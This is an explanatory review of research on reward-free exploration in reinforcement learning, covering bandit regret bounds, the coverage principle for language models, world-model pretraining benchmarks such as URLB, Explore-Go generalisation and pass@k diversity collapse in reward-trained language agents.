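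Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, compared agents that explore, choose a lever and never reconsider with agents that keep adjusting. Suppose each lever's payments have a variance of 1, and the levers' average payments differ by an amount Δ that the agent does not know. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates their result that an explore-then-commit agent has a regret of at least about (4/Δ) log T over T pulls, when T is large. The best agents that keep adjusting achieve (2/Δ) log T. For Δ = 0.5 and 10,000 pulls, these formulas give about 74 and 37, while an agent that always chose the worse lever would have a regret of 5,000.

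The factor of two comes from how precisely the agent estimates the better lever's average. After n pulls of each lever, both averages are uncertain, and the estimated difference between them has a variance of 2/n. An interleaving agent pulls the better lever so often that its estimate of that average is almost exact. After n pulls of the worse lever, its estimated difference has a variance of about 1/n, so it needs half as many pulls of that lever to reach the same precision.

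Separating exploration from exploitation adds even more regret when the length of exploration is set in advance. If the agent knows Δ, exploring for a fixed number of pulls incurs four times as much regret as exploring until the evidence is clear. Experimenters who give an exploration stage a fixed budget of steps are using the less efficient method.

A designer who trains an agent in a simulator may not care how much reward it loses while learning. What matters then is simple regret, the expected shortfall of the final choice. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) shows that the less regret an agent accumulates while exploring, the worse its final choice must be in the hardest cases. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the relation as r ≥ exp(−C · R), where r is simple regret, R is accumulated regret and C is a constant.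 If R grows like the logarithm of the number of pulls, r can fall only as a power of that number. If the agent pulls every lever equally often, r falls exponentially with the number of pulls.

With 1,000 pulls and Δ = 0.5, an agent that keeps its regret low pulls the worse lever about 55 times. If these pull counts were fixed in advance, its final estimates would rank the levers wrongly about once in 6,000 runs. With 500 pulls of each lever, the chance of a wrong ranking would be less than one in a hundred trillion, but the agent would lose about 250 in reward instead of about 28. Exploring first is therefore a good strategy when only the final policy counts, but a poor one when the agent also needs to collect reward while learning.

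A bandit, however, has no transitions to learn, so an agent that explored one without seeing rewards would learn nothing. The bandit results therefore compare two ways of scheduling exploration when rewards are visible, and they don't show whether to hide the reward.

### Coverage and the starting point

The starting-point claim needs a different kind of theorem, about what makes a trained model a good place to begin reward training. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed one for language models in *The Coverage Principle*. They measure coverage by the share of a reference policy's answers to which the model gives at most 1/N of the reference policy's probability. A low share means good coverage.

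Suppose the reference always gives the one correct answer, while the model gives it with probability 1/5 on 90 per cent of questions and 1/10,000 on the rest. For N = 16, the uncovered share is 10 per cent. If the model samples 16 answers to each question and keeps the best, it solves about 87 per cent of the questions. The shortfall of about 13 per cent is close to the uncovered share. Chen and colleagues proved that this holds in general, up to constants. For reward training itself, they describe the need for coverage as plausible but less well understood.

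Average prediction loss, the usual measure of a language model, can rank models differently from coverage. If one answer in 1,000 is of a rare kind, a set of 500 examples has a 61 per cent chance of containing none of that kind. A model that matches such a set exactly will give the rare kind a probability of zero, so its expected loss is infinite even though it fails on only 0.1 per cent of cases. The main theorem of Chen and colleagues shows that next-token training can achieve good coverage even when the average loss over whole answers is large, and that in many settings the coverage bound barely depends on answer length. In their graph-reasoning experiments, the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones kept shrinking while coverage sometimes got worse. The checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore be the wrong one to choose for reward training.

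The theorem assumes that good answers already appear reasonably often in the training data. This is often true of human text, but may not be true of records from an agent exploring without a task. The theorem also concerns a model that learns to produce answers, whereas transition data teach a model to predict what the environment will return. The theorem therefore does not imply that a model which learns to predict the result of each click will become more likely to click the right button.

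Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the principle by changing coverage directly. They rewarded models from Alibaba's Qwen family only for producing one exact line from a film. Some copies had first received SFT on data that included the line.

| Model | Original model, before | Original model, after | With SFT, before | With SFT, after |
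|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

The figures are the probabilities of producing the line before and after reward training. Qwen3-8B never produced it, so it never received a reward to learn from. In copies that Clay and colleagues had trained to avoid the line, the probability stayed at zero.

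Coverage did not fully determine how well a model learned. On one competition mathematics problem, another Qwen model started with a 3.9 per cent success rate, slightly above Qwen2-7B's rate on the film line, but rose to only 10.2 per cent. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for any of five intermediate results, it reached 92.2 per cent. A model with little coverage can therefore still learn if the reward guides it, although here the reward contained much information about the solution.

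In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested whether models that can perform each step of a solution can also produce the whole solution. The models worked on strings of five digits with two operations. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Qu trained three small models on each operation until they performed it almost perfectly, then tested them on sequences of two to four operations that included both kinds. None of the models solved any test problem in 64 attempts.

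After identical GRPO training, two of the models still solved no problems. The third reached 48 per cent because, before training, it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. SFT on 100 mixed examples raised the other two models' success rates to about 5 or 6 per cent, and GRPO then raised them to 31 and 45 per cent.

Qu's language models had learned what each operation does, much as the corridor agent has learned its ten transitions. A planner could have chained these transitions together, but the language models did not, so there was nothing for the reward to reinforce. An accurate one-step world model therefore helps reward training of such a language model only if it also makes some complete solutions likely enough to appear.

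An agent that explores before it has a task also doesn't know which behaviour it will need to make likely. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) examined methods that learn a set of skills without reward by making each skill visit recognisably different states. They proved that these skills do not include the best policy for every possible reward. But the average of the skills, weighted as the method weights them, is the best starting point for the worst-case reward, if the difficulty of adapting is measured by the information-theoretic distance between the states the agent visits before and after adapting.

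In a corridor with two skills, going left and going right, this starting point is an even mixture of the two. The measured amount of adaptation is log 2 whichever end has the reward. An agent that starts by always going right needs no adaptation if the reward is on the right, but by this measure it can never adapt to a reward on the left. The measure does not include the number of gradient steps a network needs. A designer who has some idea of the coming tasks could choose a better mixture.

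### What an agent with many goals must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered an agent that can already reach many goals, however it learned to do so. They concluded that its choices reveal the environment's transition probabilities.

Suppose the corridor floor is slippery and a move right from cell 2 succeeds 80 per cent of the time. An experimenter offers the agent two goals: to have at most k successes in its next 100 moves right from cell 2, or to have more than k. The agent indicates its choice by its first action. A competent agent will choose "more" when k is 50 and "at most" when k is 95. It switches when k is around 80, so the experimenter can estimate the probability of success from the switching point, even if the agent has no separate world model to inspect.

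Suppose an agent achieves every goal of up to n successive parts at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The error in a transition probability P recovered from the agent's choices is then at most √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))). With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.19 for n = 11, 0.06 for n = 101 and 0.02 for n = 1,001. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover anything about the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results.

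They also tried the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, training agents on records of random behaviour. Agents with longer records could handle longer goals, and their choices yielded more accurate models. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe, and reduced the number of goals an agent must master.

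The theorem shows that a sufficiently general agent must have transition knowledge, but it does not show that any order of training is better. An agent that trained on rewards for enough different goals would have to acquire the same knowledge, even without an exploration stage. An agent that trains on a single goal does not have to acquire it. In the corridor with the goal at cell 4, for example, "always go right" is a perfect policy and reveals almost nothing about the cells.

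The theorem also does not cover every kind of generalisation. Richens and colleagues point out that reaching new goals in the same environment requires strictly less knowledge than adapting to changes in the environment. To adapt to such changes, an agent needs to know which variables cause which, and transition probabilities do not always determine this.

### Assumptions that large networks break

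Kearns and Singh noted that their proof requires the agent to observe the true state and the states to be few enough to treat one by one. Language agents meet neither condition. The text an agent sees seldom shows everything that matters about a website or a computer. If that text is treated as the state, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, so a bound proportional to S², the square of the number of states, is too large to be useful.

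Results for linear models don't depend on the number of states, but they require suitable features in advance. A pretrained network may supply useful features, but no theorem guarantees that these make the environment's transitions linear. Chen and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the model can reproduce the data distribution exactly, although they prove weaker results without this assumption. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file may be unable to return to its earlier state, and letting it explore such actions freely may do too much harm.

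The theorems on reward-free exploration also assume that the agent keeps its data intact and plans from it perfectly. A neural network stores what it has learned in weights that reward training then changes, so it may lose some of its knowledge of transitions before using it. The bounds cover the number of episodes the agent needs, but not how many updates a network needs to learn from them or how much it retains after later training.

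## Trials in simulated robots and games

A simulated robot's joint angles vary continuously, so it has to store what it learns in neural networks rather than in a table of transitions. Researchers have tested whether an agent with such networks learns later tasks faster if it first explores without a task. One group of trials changes only the reward and keeps the robot and its surroundings the same. Another group, mostly in mazes and video games, tests whether wide exploration helps an agent in levels it has never seen.

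### Three families of intrinsic reward

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, sort intrinsic rewards into three families.

Knowledge-based rewards send the agent where its predictions are unreliable. The simplest pays for prediction error, and so has the weakness Schmidhuber's work addressed: a coin that flips at random pays forever. A method called Disagreement avoids this by training five world models g₁ to g₅ and paying the variance of their predictions:

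r = Var[g₁(s, a), …, g₅(s, a)]

For an action the agent has never tried, the five models might predict 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, which gives a variance of 0.2. After enough coin flips, all five predict 0.5, so the variance is zero even though the coin is as unpredictable as before. Henaff's algorithm also explores where its models disagree.

Data-based rewards pay for reaching states unlike those the agent remembers. They use the distances from the current state s to its nearest neighbours s₁ to s_K in a sample of past experience:

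r = Σ log ‖s − sⱼ‖

If the two nearest remembered states are 1 and 2 units away, the reward is log 1 + log 2, or about 0.7. If they are 10 and 20 units away, it is about 5.3. An agent that pursues this reward spreads out over the states it can reach, even where it could already predict what would happen.

Competence-based rewards pay for skills that an observer could tell apart. The agent draws a skill number w at random and acts on it, while a second network q guesses from the resulting state which skill the agent is using:

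r = log q(w | s) + constant

With 16 skills, the constant is log 16, so the reward is 0 for a state that is no help in identifying the skill and about 2.8 for a state that identifies it with certainty. Eysenbach's theorem about the best starting point for an unknown reward concerns skills of this kind, such as going left and going right in the corridor.

### The 2021 benchmark

Before 2021, researchers tested these rewards with different learning algorithms and tasks, which made them hard to compare. URLB, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, gave them a common test with three simulated robots: a two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane, a four-legged robot, and the Jaco arm, which has a three-fingered gripper. Each robot has four tasks. Both legged robots have to stand, walk and run. The walker also has to flip, and the four-legged robot has to jump. The arm has to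 reach a different position in each task.

Laskin and colleagues ran eight methods that differed only in their intrinsic reward. Each agent explored for up to 2 million steps without a task. The experimenters then copied its network weights, emptied its store of experience and trained it for 100,000 steps on a task reward. They did this ten times for each task using the robots' joint readings as input, and again using camera images. An agent scores 100 per cent if it matches one that trained on the task reward for 2 million steps.

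The experimenters emptied the store between stages, so only the weights carried over. This makes the benchmark close to a test of the starting-point claim. But the comparison agent began task training with random weights, so the benchmark cannot show whether an effect came from exploring or from long training of any kind.

No method came near 100 per cent on most tasks, and the best averaged between 40 and 70. When agents received joint readings, starting from random weights worked about as well as most pretraining methods. Pretraining helped more with images, where the network also has to learn to interpret them. Within these averages, results differed greatly between intrinsic rewards. On the four-legged walking task with joint readings, an agent with random weights scored 229. Pretraining with random network distillation, which rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random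 network, raised this to 826. Pretraining with ordinary prediction error as the reward lowered it to 143.

Skill learning did worst overall. On one of the arm's reaching tasks, the best-known skill method, DIAYN, lowered the score from 116 to 11. Laskin and colleagues suspect that the skill sets were too small. With only 16 skills, a robot can make each one distinguishable by lying on the ground in a different position. Earlier skill experiments had often used simulators that end an episode when the robot falls, which implicitly signals to the agent that staying upright is useful.

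Exploring for longer often failed to help. The benchmark included 18 comparisons of pretraining length, one for each combination of three families of reward, three robots and two kinds of input. In nine of them, later performance stayed level or fell as pretraining went on. For example, with one coverage method, the walker's running score from images was 135 after 100,000 steps of pretraining but 87 after 2 million. If the agents had been accumulating reusable knowledge, more exploration should not have lowered their scores.

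### Keeping a world model

Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, attributed the poor scores to what the agents retained from exploration. An agent in URLB had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which predicted future reward. Both adapted to the intrinsic reward during exploration. In the corridor, a critic trained on novelty would rate cell 0 highly if the agent had seldom been there, but that rating would be useless once the goal appeared at cell 4. The agent could reuse its knowledge of where each move leads, but these agents had no part that stored it for later tasks.

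Rajeswar and colleagues used Dreamer, an agent that compresses each image into a compact state and learns to predict the next compact state from the action. Dreamer trains its actor and critic on imagined sequences from this world model. An earlier method, Plan2Explore, gives Dreamer the disagreement reward during exploration. The average URLB scores from images show how much the world model matters:

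| Agent | No pretraining | Pretraining for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Without a world model | 17.7% | 39.0% |
| With a world model | 28.2% | 76.6% |

Pretraining added 21 points without a world model and 48 points with one. With a world model, longer exploration also improved scores on average for all three families of intrinsic reward, which it had not done without one.

The researchers then tested which parts of the pretrained agent to keep. Keeping the world model gave the largest gain, and keeping the critic made every robot perform worse. The pretrained actor helped the walker slightly and the four-legged robot a great deal, but harmed the arm. The legged robots receive some reward at almost every step, so an actor that already moves around quickly produces useful experience. The arm receives reward only near its target, and an actor trained to keep seeking unfamiliar states can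 move it past the target.

Keeping only the parts that were useful for each robot raised Plan2Explore's score from 76.6 to 83.1 per cent. Adding a planner that simulates many action sequences before each real step raised it to 88.9 per cent, and collecting the exploration data with a different curiosity reward raised it to 93.6 per cent.

The agents behind these percentages had only 100,000 steps of task training, but they also used 2 million steps for exploration. A fairer comparison for a single task is with a Dreamer agent that trains on the task reward for 2 million steps. The table gives raw scores on half of the tasks, with images as input.

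| Task | No pretraining or world model | Disagreement, no world model | Rajeswar and colleagues | Dreamer, task reward throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker: stand | 212 | 552 | 973 | 909 |
| Walker: run | 41 | 154 | 596 | 724 |
| Four-legged: jump | 278 | 194 | 822 | 753 |
| Four-legged: run | 156 | 143 | 642 | 904 |
| Arm: top left | 40 | 127 | 197 | 233 |
| Arm: bottom right | 23 | 90 | 192 | 231 |

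The agent that trained on the task reward throughout scored higher on nine of the 12 tasks, although it took slightly fewer steps in total. A designer with one known task would usually have done better to train on its reward from the start. Exploring first saves steps when there are several tasks, because one exploration stage serves all four tasks for the same robot. Preparing for four tasks this way takes 2.4 million steps instead of 8 million. Even preparing for two takes 2.2 million instead of 4 million, which agrees with the theorems on a short list of tasks.

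The results fit the knowledge claim well, since the robot stayed the same and only the reward changed. They also show its limits, because an arm that explored without learning the task's reward function still had to look for its target, as the corridor agent does when the goal moves. Letting some agents learn the reward function during exploration helped the arm but made little difference for the legged robots.

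The world models were also incomplete, and during task training the agents were still learning transitions that they had missed or predicted badly while exploring. Across the tasks, the more a model's predictions changed during this training, the worse the agent did if it planned with the old model instead of the updated one (a correlation of −0.62).

Rajeswar and colleagues note that URLB is easy for a world model because the environment is almost identical in pretraining and fine-tuning. They therefore pretrained agents on undisturbed robots, then trained them to walk with delays, random noise and altered bodies. The pretrained agents did better than agents that trained from scratch for the same 100,000 steps. With mild or moderate disturbances, the pretrained four-legged robot also outperformed an agent that had trained on the disturbed task for a million steps.

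### Reusing stored experience

Each URLB agent collected up to 2 million transitions before it was given a task, then discarded them. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) kept data of this kind and discarded the exploring agent. Their method, ExORL, labels each stored transition with the reward it would have earned under a new task, then trains a policy from these records alone, which is called offline reinforcement learning. In the corridor with the goal at cell 4, the move right from cell 3 is labelled 1 and the other moves are labelled 0. If the goal moves to cell 0, the same transitions can be reused with new labels.

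Offline training usually calls for special algorithms because an agent may overestimate the value of an action that is missing from its data, and it cannot correct the mistake by trying the action (Kim, Park and Levine, 2024, *Unsupervised-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*). Yarats and colleagues found that ordinary algorithms matched or outperformed the specialised ones when trained on exploratory data. Broad data probably leave fewer actions untried and so fewer values to overestimate. The result shows that one body of reward-free experience can serve different tasks, provided that a program can compute the reward for a stored transition. Because the study compared learning algorithms, it does not by itself show that exploring beats spending the same steps on the task.

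Kim and colleagues reused both stored data and pretrained weights. Their method has four stages:

1. A network ξ gives each state a position, so that the distance between two positions matches the number of steps between the states.
2. The agent draws a direction z at random and earns (ξ(s′) − ξ(s)) · z for moving that way. It learns one policy and one value function that cover all directions.
3. When a task arrives, the agent selects the direction that best matches its goal or reward.
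4. It continues training on the task reward by acting in the environment, with the stored data still available.

In the corridor, ξ could be the cell number. The direction z = +1 then gives a reward of 1 for each step right and −1 for each step left, and z = −1 does the reverse. If the agent is in cell 2 and the goal is in cell 4, the agent selects z = +1. For tasks without a single goal, a small sample of rewards is enough to choose the direction. In the robot-control tasks, the researchers used reward labels for about 0.2 per cent of the stored transitions.

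This experiment has a better control than URLB because other agents pretrained on the same stored data, but with the task reward, before continuing in the environment. The table gives scores before and after the training in the environment. Kim and colleagues also used the IQL algorithm inside their own method for these tasks, while Cal-QL is a specialised method for moving from stored data to live training. In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot must find its way through a large maze, and in the Kitchen tasks, a robot arm must complete four household actions in order.

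| Task and data set | IQL, task reward | Cal-QL, task reward | Reward-free pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze ultra, diverse | 13 → 29 | 5 → 5 | 22 → 54 |
| AntMaze ultra, play | 17 → 29 | 15 → 13 | 17 → 58 |
| AntMaze large, diverse | 40 → 59 | 33 → 95 | 11 → 95 |
| AntMaze large, play | 41 → 51 | 26 → 90 | 14 → 88 |
| Kitchen, partial | 40 → 60 | 67 → 79 | 48 → 75 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 48 → 48 | 38 → 80 | 48 → 74 |

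In the large mazes, IQL with the task reward started live training well ahead of the reward-free agent but finished far behind it. The reward-free agent's advantage therefore came from how it learned during live training, as the starting-point claim predicts. Both agents had the same records, so access to more data cannot explain the advantage. Reward-free pretraining was clearly better than Cal-QL only in the two largest mazes, and it was slightly worse in the kitchen.

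Kim and colleagues attribute the advantage to better internal features. When they pretrained networks on a single task reward, the features of successive states became more alike, which makes it harder for the value function to tell those states apart. Training on many directions reduced this effect. They also found that transferring the value function mattered more than transferring the policy. In URLB, keeping the value function did harm, but there it had learned to predict one kind of novelty. In the newer method it predicted progress in many directions, and the researchers rescaled the task reward to match its earlier training.

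The pretrained agents did not collect these data themselves, so the experiment tests reward-free learning more directly than it tests exploration. Kim and colleagues warn that their method may lose its advantage on narrow data already tailored to the task. They expect it to work best on highly diverse data, which an exploration stage can supply.

### World models and intrinsic rewards since 2025

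To find which intrinsic reward produces the most useful world model, Keller and colleagues put their 24 objectives into a newer version of Dreamer. In their tests of later learning, they discarded the exploring actor and critic and trained new ones for the task. The agents kept only their world model and stored experience, so no gain could have come from reusing the exploration policy.

The first tests covered 25 robot-control tasks, with joint readings as input, after a million steps of exploration. Many of the agents learned policies from experience simulated by their world models, and these policies matched an agent trained on the task reward before the agents had taken any steps in pursuit of the task. To identify which states earned reward, they used a separate network that had learned to predict the task reward from experience gathered while exploring. That reward did not affect where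 the agents went or their world models.

The other main test was Craftax, a game in which an agent gathers materials and combines them into tools. Without practising the task, the best pretrained agent scored only 51 per cent as much as an agent trained on the task. After 500,000 steps of practice, its score rose to 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The agent from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8.

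However, the pretrained agent had already explored for 5 million steps, so its total was 5.5 million, and exploring first was slower for reaching this one score. It would start to save steps with a second task, if that task benefited as much. It could also be worthwhile for a single task if reward-free steps took less effort than steps that someone has to score.

The most successful reward in Craftax, called Never Give Up, multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's whole history. Curiosity rewards did best as a group. Many of the coverage and skill rewards that had beaten random actions in the robot tasks did not beat them in Craftax before task training. More complex rewards did not always do better. Across nine settings, rewarding the world model's plain prediction error gave an average gain of 17.7 per cent, while a well-known version that learns special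 features for the purpose gave 12.8 per cent.

More preparation could also do harm, as it had in URLB. Before task training in the environment, Keller and colleagues gave the new policies 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates in imagination. For a walking robot, more updates improved both the initial score and later learning. In Craftax, 50,000 updates gave a better initial score than 5,000 but slowed later learning. Using 500,000 updates did not raise the initial score further and badly impaired later learning. The researchers suggest that the world model was accurate about familiar situations but poor on the transitions needed for further progress, so the policy became committed to what the model already covered.

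An exploring agent can also damage itself, since it has no task reward to make it careful. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) tested this in a grid with lava, which ends the episode, and ice, which makes the agent slip at random. An agent that sought information discovered the most states in 10,000 steps, but it kept returning to the ice to learn its unpredictable effects and often slid into the lava. An agent that sought empowerment, or control over what happens next, stayed in its starting state and so never died.

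An agent rewarded with the sum of the two rewards did better than agents given either alone. It explored most of the grid and had the best ratio of discoveries to deaths, because it avoided places where its actions had unreliable results. The benefit was smaller when Mantiuk and colleagues repeated the test with a Dreamer agent, which had to learn its own description of the grid from images. For a physical robot, the choice of intrinsic reward may therefore matter as much for safety as for what the robot learns.

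### When the background gives away the answer

The trials so far gave agents new rewards, usually in the environment they had explored. An agent may instead have to pursue the same kind of goal in a level it has never seen. Jiang and colleagues tested an easy version of this in a small grid, where agents started from a new corner. The agents could have visited that corner during training, and those that explored widely had. Weltevrede and colleagues call such states reachable. They asked whether exploration also helps with unreachable states, which no sequence of actions could have led to in training.

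The example is a small cross with the goal at its centre. Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starts the agent on a different arm. The agent can move to the centre or jump to a neighbouring arm, but it cannot change the background. In the table, A to D stand for the four colours, each entry is the best action, and bold marks the starting positions.

| Background | Top arm | Right arm | Bottom arm | Left arm |
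|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **down** | left | up | right |
| B | down | **left** | up | right |
| C | down | left | **up** | right |
| D | down | left | up | **right** |

An agent that has learned the best routes moves straight to the centre, so from then on it trains almost entirely on the four bold entries. Two rules fit these entries perfectly, and the network could learn either one. The first depends on the arm (at the top go down, on the right go left, and so on), and the second depends on the background colour (on A go down, on B go left).

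If the agent also visits the other arms, it trains on all 16 combinations. The arm rule is right in all 16, the colour rule in only four. The extra states matter because they break the link between colour and action, even though they don't help the agent solve the training levels, where it already knows the best route from each start. On a white background, only the arm rule works.

The experiment supported this. An ordinary PPO agent solved all four training levels but did not reliably solve the same cross on a new background. *Explore-Go*, the paper that introduced both the example and the method of the same name, made the agent take up to eight random actions at the start of each training episode before PPO took over. This agent learned more slowly and ended with a similar training score, but did significantly better on the new background. Weltevrede and colleagues compare the effect to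 data augmentation in image recognition, where a designer alters pictures in ways that should not change the answer. In Explore-Go, the agent finds the altered examples by exploring the environment.

### Extra states with wrong values

An agent should not necessarily explore as much as possible, because variety is not all that matters. Weltevrede and colleagues found that random transitions slightly improved generalisation but also made the agent's value estimates less accurate.

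The errors arise because the agent sets a move's value from its own estimate for the next state. Suppose the corridor agent, with the goal at cell 4, tries moving left from cell 1 to cell 0 but never tries anything from cell 0. The correct value of cell 0 is 0.73, so the move left is worth 0.66. If the network estimates cell 0 at 1.0 instead, the agent sets the move's value to 0.90. It correctly values moving right at 0.81, so it now rates the wrong direction higher. An exploring agent visits many states in which it never tries the actions its own policy would take next, so it makes many such errors. To fit them, the network may have to learn new false rules that combine, for example, colour and position.

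Explore-Go reduces this problem by training the main agent only on the part of each episode after exploration stops, so its values come from following its own policy.

Weltevrede and colleagues tested the method in Four Rooms, a grid in which the goal, the doorways and the agent's starting position change between levels. Agents trained on 200 levels and were tested on 200 others, with combinations of goal and doorways that they could not have reached in training. Explore-Go improved test performance with both PPO and DQN, a standard value-based algorithm. Because the comparison counted the exploratory steps, the Explore-Go agents did better on the test levels with less training data than the ordinary agents. With PPO they did somewhat worse on the training levels, so a designer who looked only at training scores would think the method had failed.

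The researchers then compared Explore-Go with a component of Jiang and colleagues' full method, in which several copies of the agent collect experience in parallel. Each copy gives its exploration bonus a different weight, so some keep exploring until training ends. This agent covered more of the environment than Explore-Go did, but its value estimates were less accurate and it generalised worse. Raising the exploration bonus of an ordinary DQN agent from 0.01 to 0.5 had a similar result, so wider coverage alone was not enough to improve generalisation. The researchers acknowledge that these comparisons do not prove that value errors caused the difference, because the methods also differ in other ways.

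### From simple rooms to video games

Explore-Go also worked in a harder setting, a maze in the first-person game environment ViZDoom, where the agent sees only what is in front of it and must find a green vest. The agent's network stores a memory of earlier views, and the experimenters cleared it after the exploratory steps so that each attempt looked like a fresh start. Agents with and without Explore-Go scored about the same in training, but those with it did significantly better when the goal and starting position were new.

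Results on Procgen, a collection of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, were much weaker. In *Explore-Go*, agents trained on 200 levels of each game and were tested on levels drawn from the full range. A separate agent, rewarded for novelty by random network distillation, explored for up to 200 steps at the start of each episode. The method made no clear difference in 11 games. It may have helped in three and hurt in two, but these differences are uncertain because there were only five runs per game.

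The three games that seemed to benefit may have done so because they all contain other objects that move by themselves, so the scene changes even if the player hardly does anything. In the other games, the agent has to move effectively to reach a new situation, and the exploring agent may not have been good enough at this. Exploration rewards that work in one fixed level often work badly when every episode brings a different one. The exploration steps then use training time and add little variety. The successful tests mostly involved reaching a place or position, so they provide little evidence about tasks with other kinds of goals.

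None of these experiments has a separate exploration stage, because Explore-Go explores at the start of every episode throughout training. The experiments support broad experience during reward training, but they do not show that exploring first and then optimising reward produces an agent that generalises better.

The cross suggests how a separate exploration stage could fail. Suppose an agent visited all 16 combinations before it had a task, and PPO then trained it on the four levels in the usual way. Once it had learned the best routes, its training data would shrink to the four bold entries again, and the colour rule would fit them as well as before. The early experience would help only if something from it lasted, such as features that already separated position from colour, or stored transitions that the agent kept using while it trained on reward.

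## A controlled experiment with language agents in grid puzzles

In *Internalizing World Models via Self-Play Finetuning for Agentic RL*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an exploration stage helps a language model's later reward training. They had small language models play puzzle games, used SFT to train them to describe each position and predict the next one, and then trained them on reward. The method is called SPA, for Self Play Agent, although the puzzles are single-player.

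### How reward training narrowed the agents

The study used three games. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target but cannot pull it, so a box in the wrong corner is stuck. In FrozenLake, the player crosses slippery ice to a goal without falling into a hole, and may slide in a direction it did not choose. The Sudoku puzzles use a 4-by-4 grid with six empty cells. In each game, the model reads the board as text, replies with some reasoning and one or more moves, and then reads the new board.

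The researchers first trained four models with PPO on the task reward alone. In Sokoban and FrozenLake, pass@1 rose for every model, though in two cases by less than a point. Pass@8 fell in seven of the 12 combinations of model and game, rose in three and stayed at zero in two. One fall was only 0.4 points, but others were large. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Sokoban pass@1 rose from 16.3 to 25.6 per cent while pass@8 fell from 47.3 to 34.0.

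If pass@1 is the average over the same eight attempts, dividing it by pass@8 gives the average success rate on the puzzles the model solved at least once. That rate rose from 34 to 75 per cent. The trained model was much more reliable on a smaller set of puzzles, a pattern known as exploration collapse or diversity collapse.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues blame unfamiliar states. They measured perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would leave a model as uncertain as it is about the next token. A Sokoban cell can hold one of seven symbols, so guessing uniformly among them would give a perplexity of 7. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a perplexity of 164 on the Sokoban boards and 187 on FrozenLake. Its perplexity was only 6 on the household simulation ALFWorld and 12 on the shopping site WebShop, which are both described in ordinary English, and pass@8 rose on both during reward training.

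The comparison is suggestive but rests on five environments that differ in many ways. Sudoku's perplexity was 15.5, not far above WebShop's, yet Qwen2.5-1.5B's pass@8 on Sudoku fell from 11.3 per cent to zero. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a related fault they call premature exploitation, in which language agents tend to act on what they already know before they have learned enough about an unfamiliar environment.

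### The dispute over pass@k

Researchers had already been debating the same pattern in mathematics and programming, where a program checks each answer and supplies the reward. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 kept falling.

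Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time. Its pass@1 is 10 per cent and its pass@8 is 57 per cent. Training then raises the success rate on the first problem to 60 per cent and lowers it on the second to zero. Pass@1 triples to 30 per cent, but pass@8 drops to 50 per cent, and more attempts cannot raise it above that. Yue and colleagues found this pattern after training, when more problems had success rates near 100 per cent and more had a rate of zero.

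The researchers concluded that reward training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce and adds no new ones. They also checked two simpler explanations. Lucky guesses could inflate the untrained model's score, but when they read its reasoning on 25 hard school-level problems it had solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Trained models also give less varied answers, but the trained model still fell short of the untrained one after the researchers raised its sampling randomness until its answers were equally varied.

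In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@k falls but dispute what this implies. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which quickly approaches 1 as k grows. A problem that the model solves once in eight training attempts has an estimated p of 1/8, which gives a pass@256 of 1 to 14 decimal places. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the model's behaviour on other problems. In their run, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised pass@1 on two hard test sets from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent but lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

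A falling average can therefore hide some gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues followed problems that the model had failed 256 times in a row before training. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the untrained model's.

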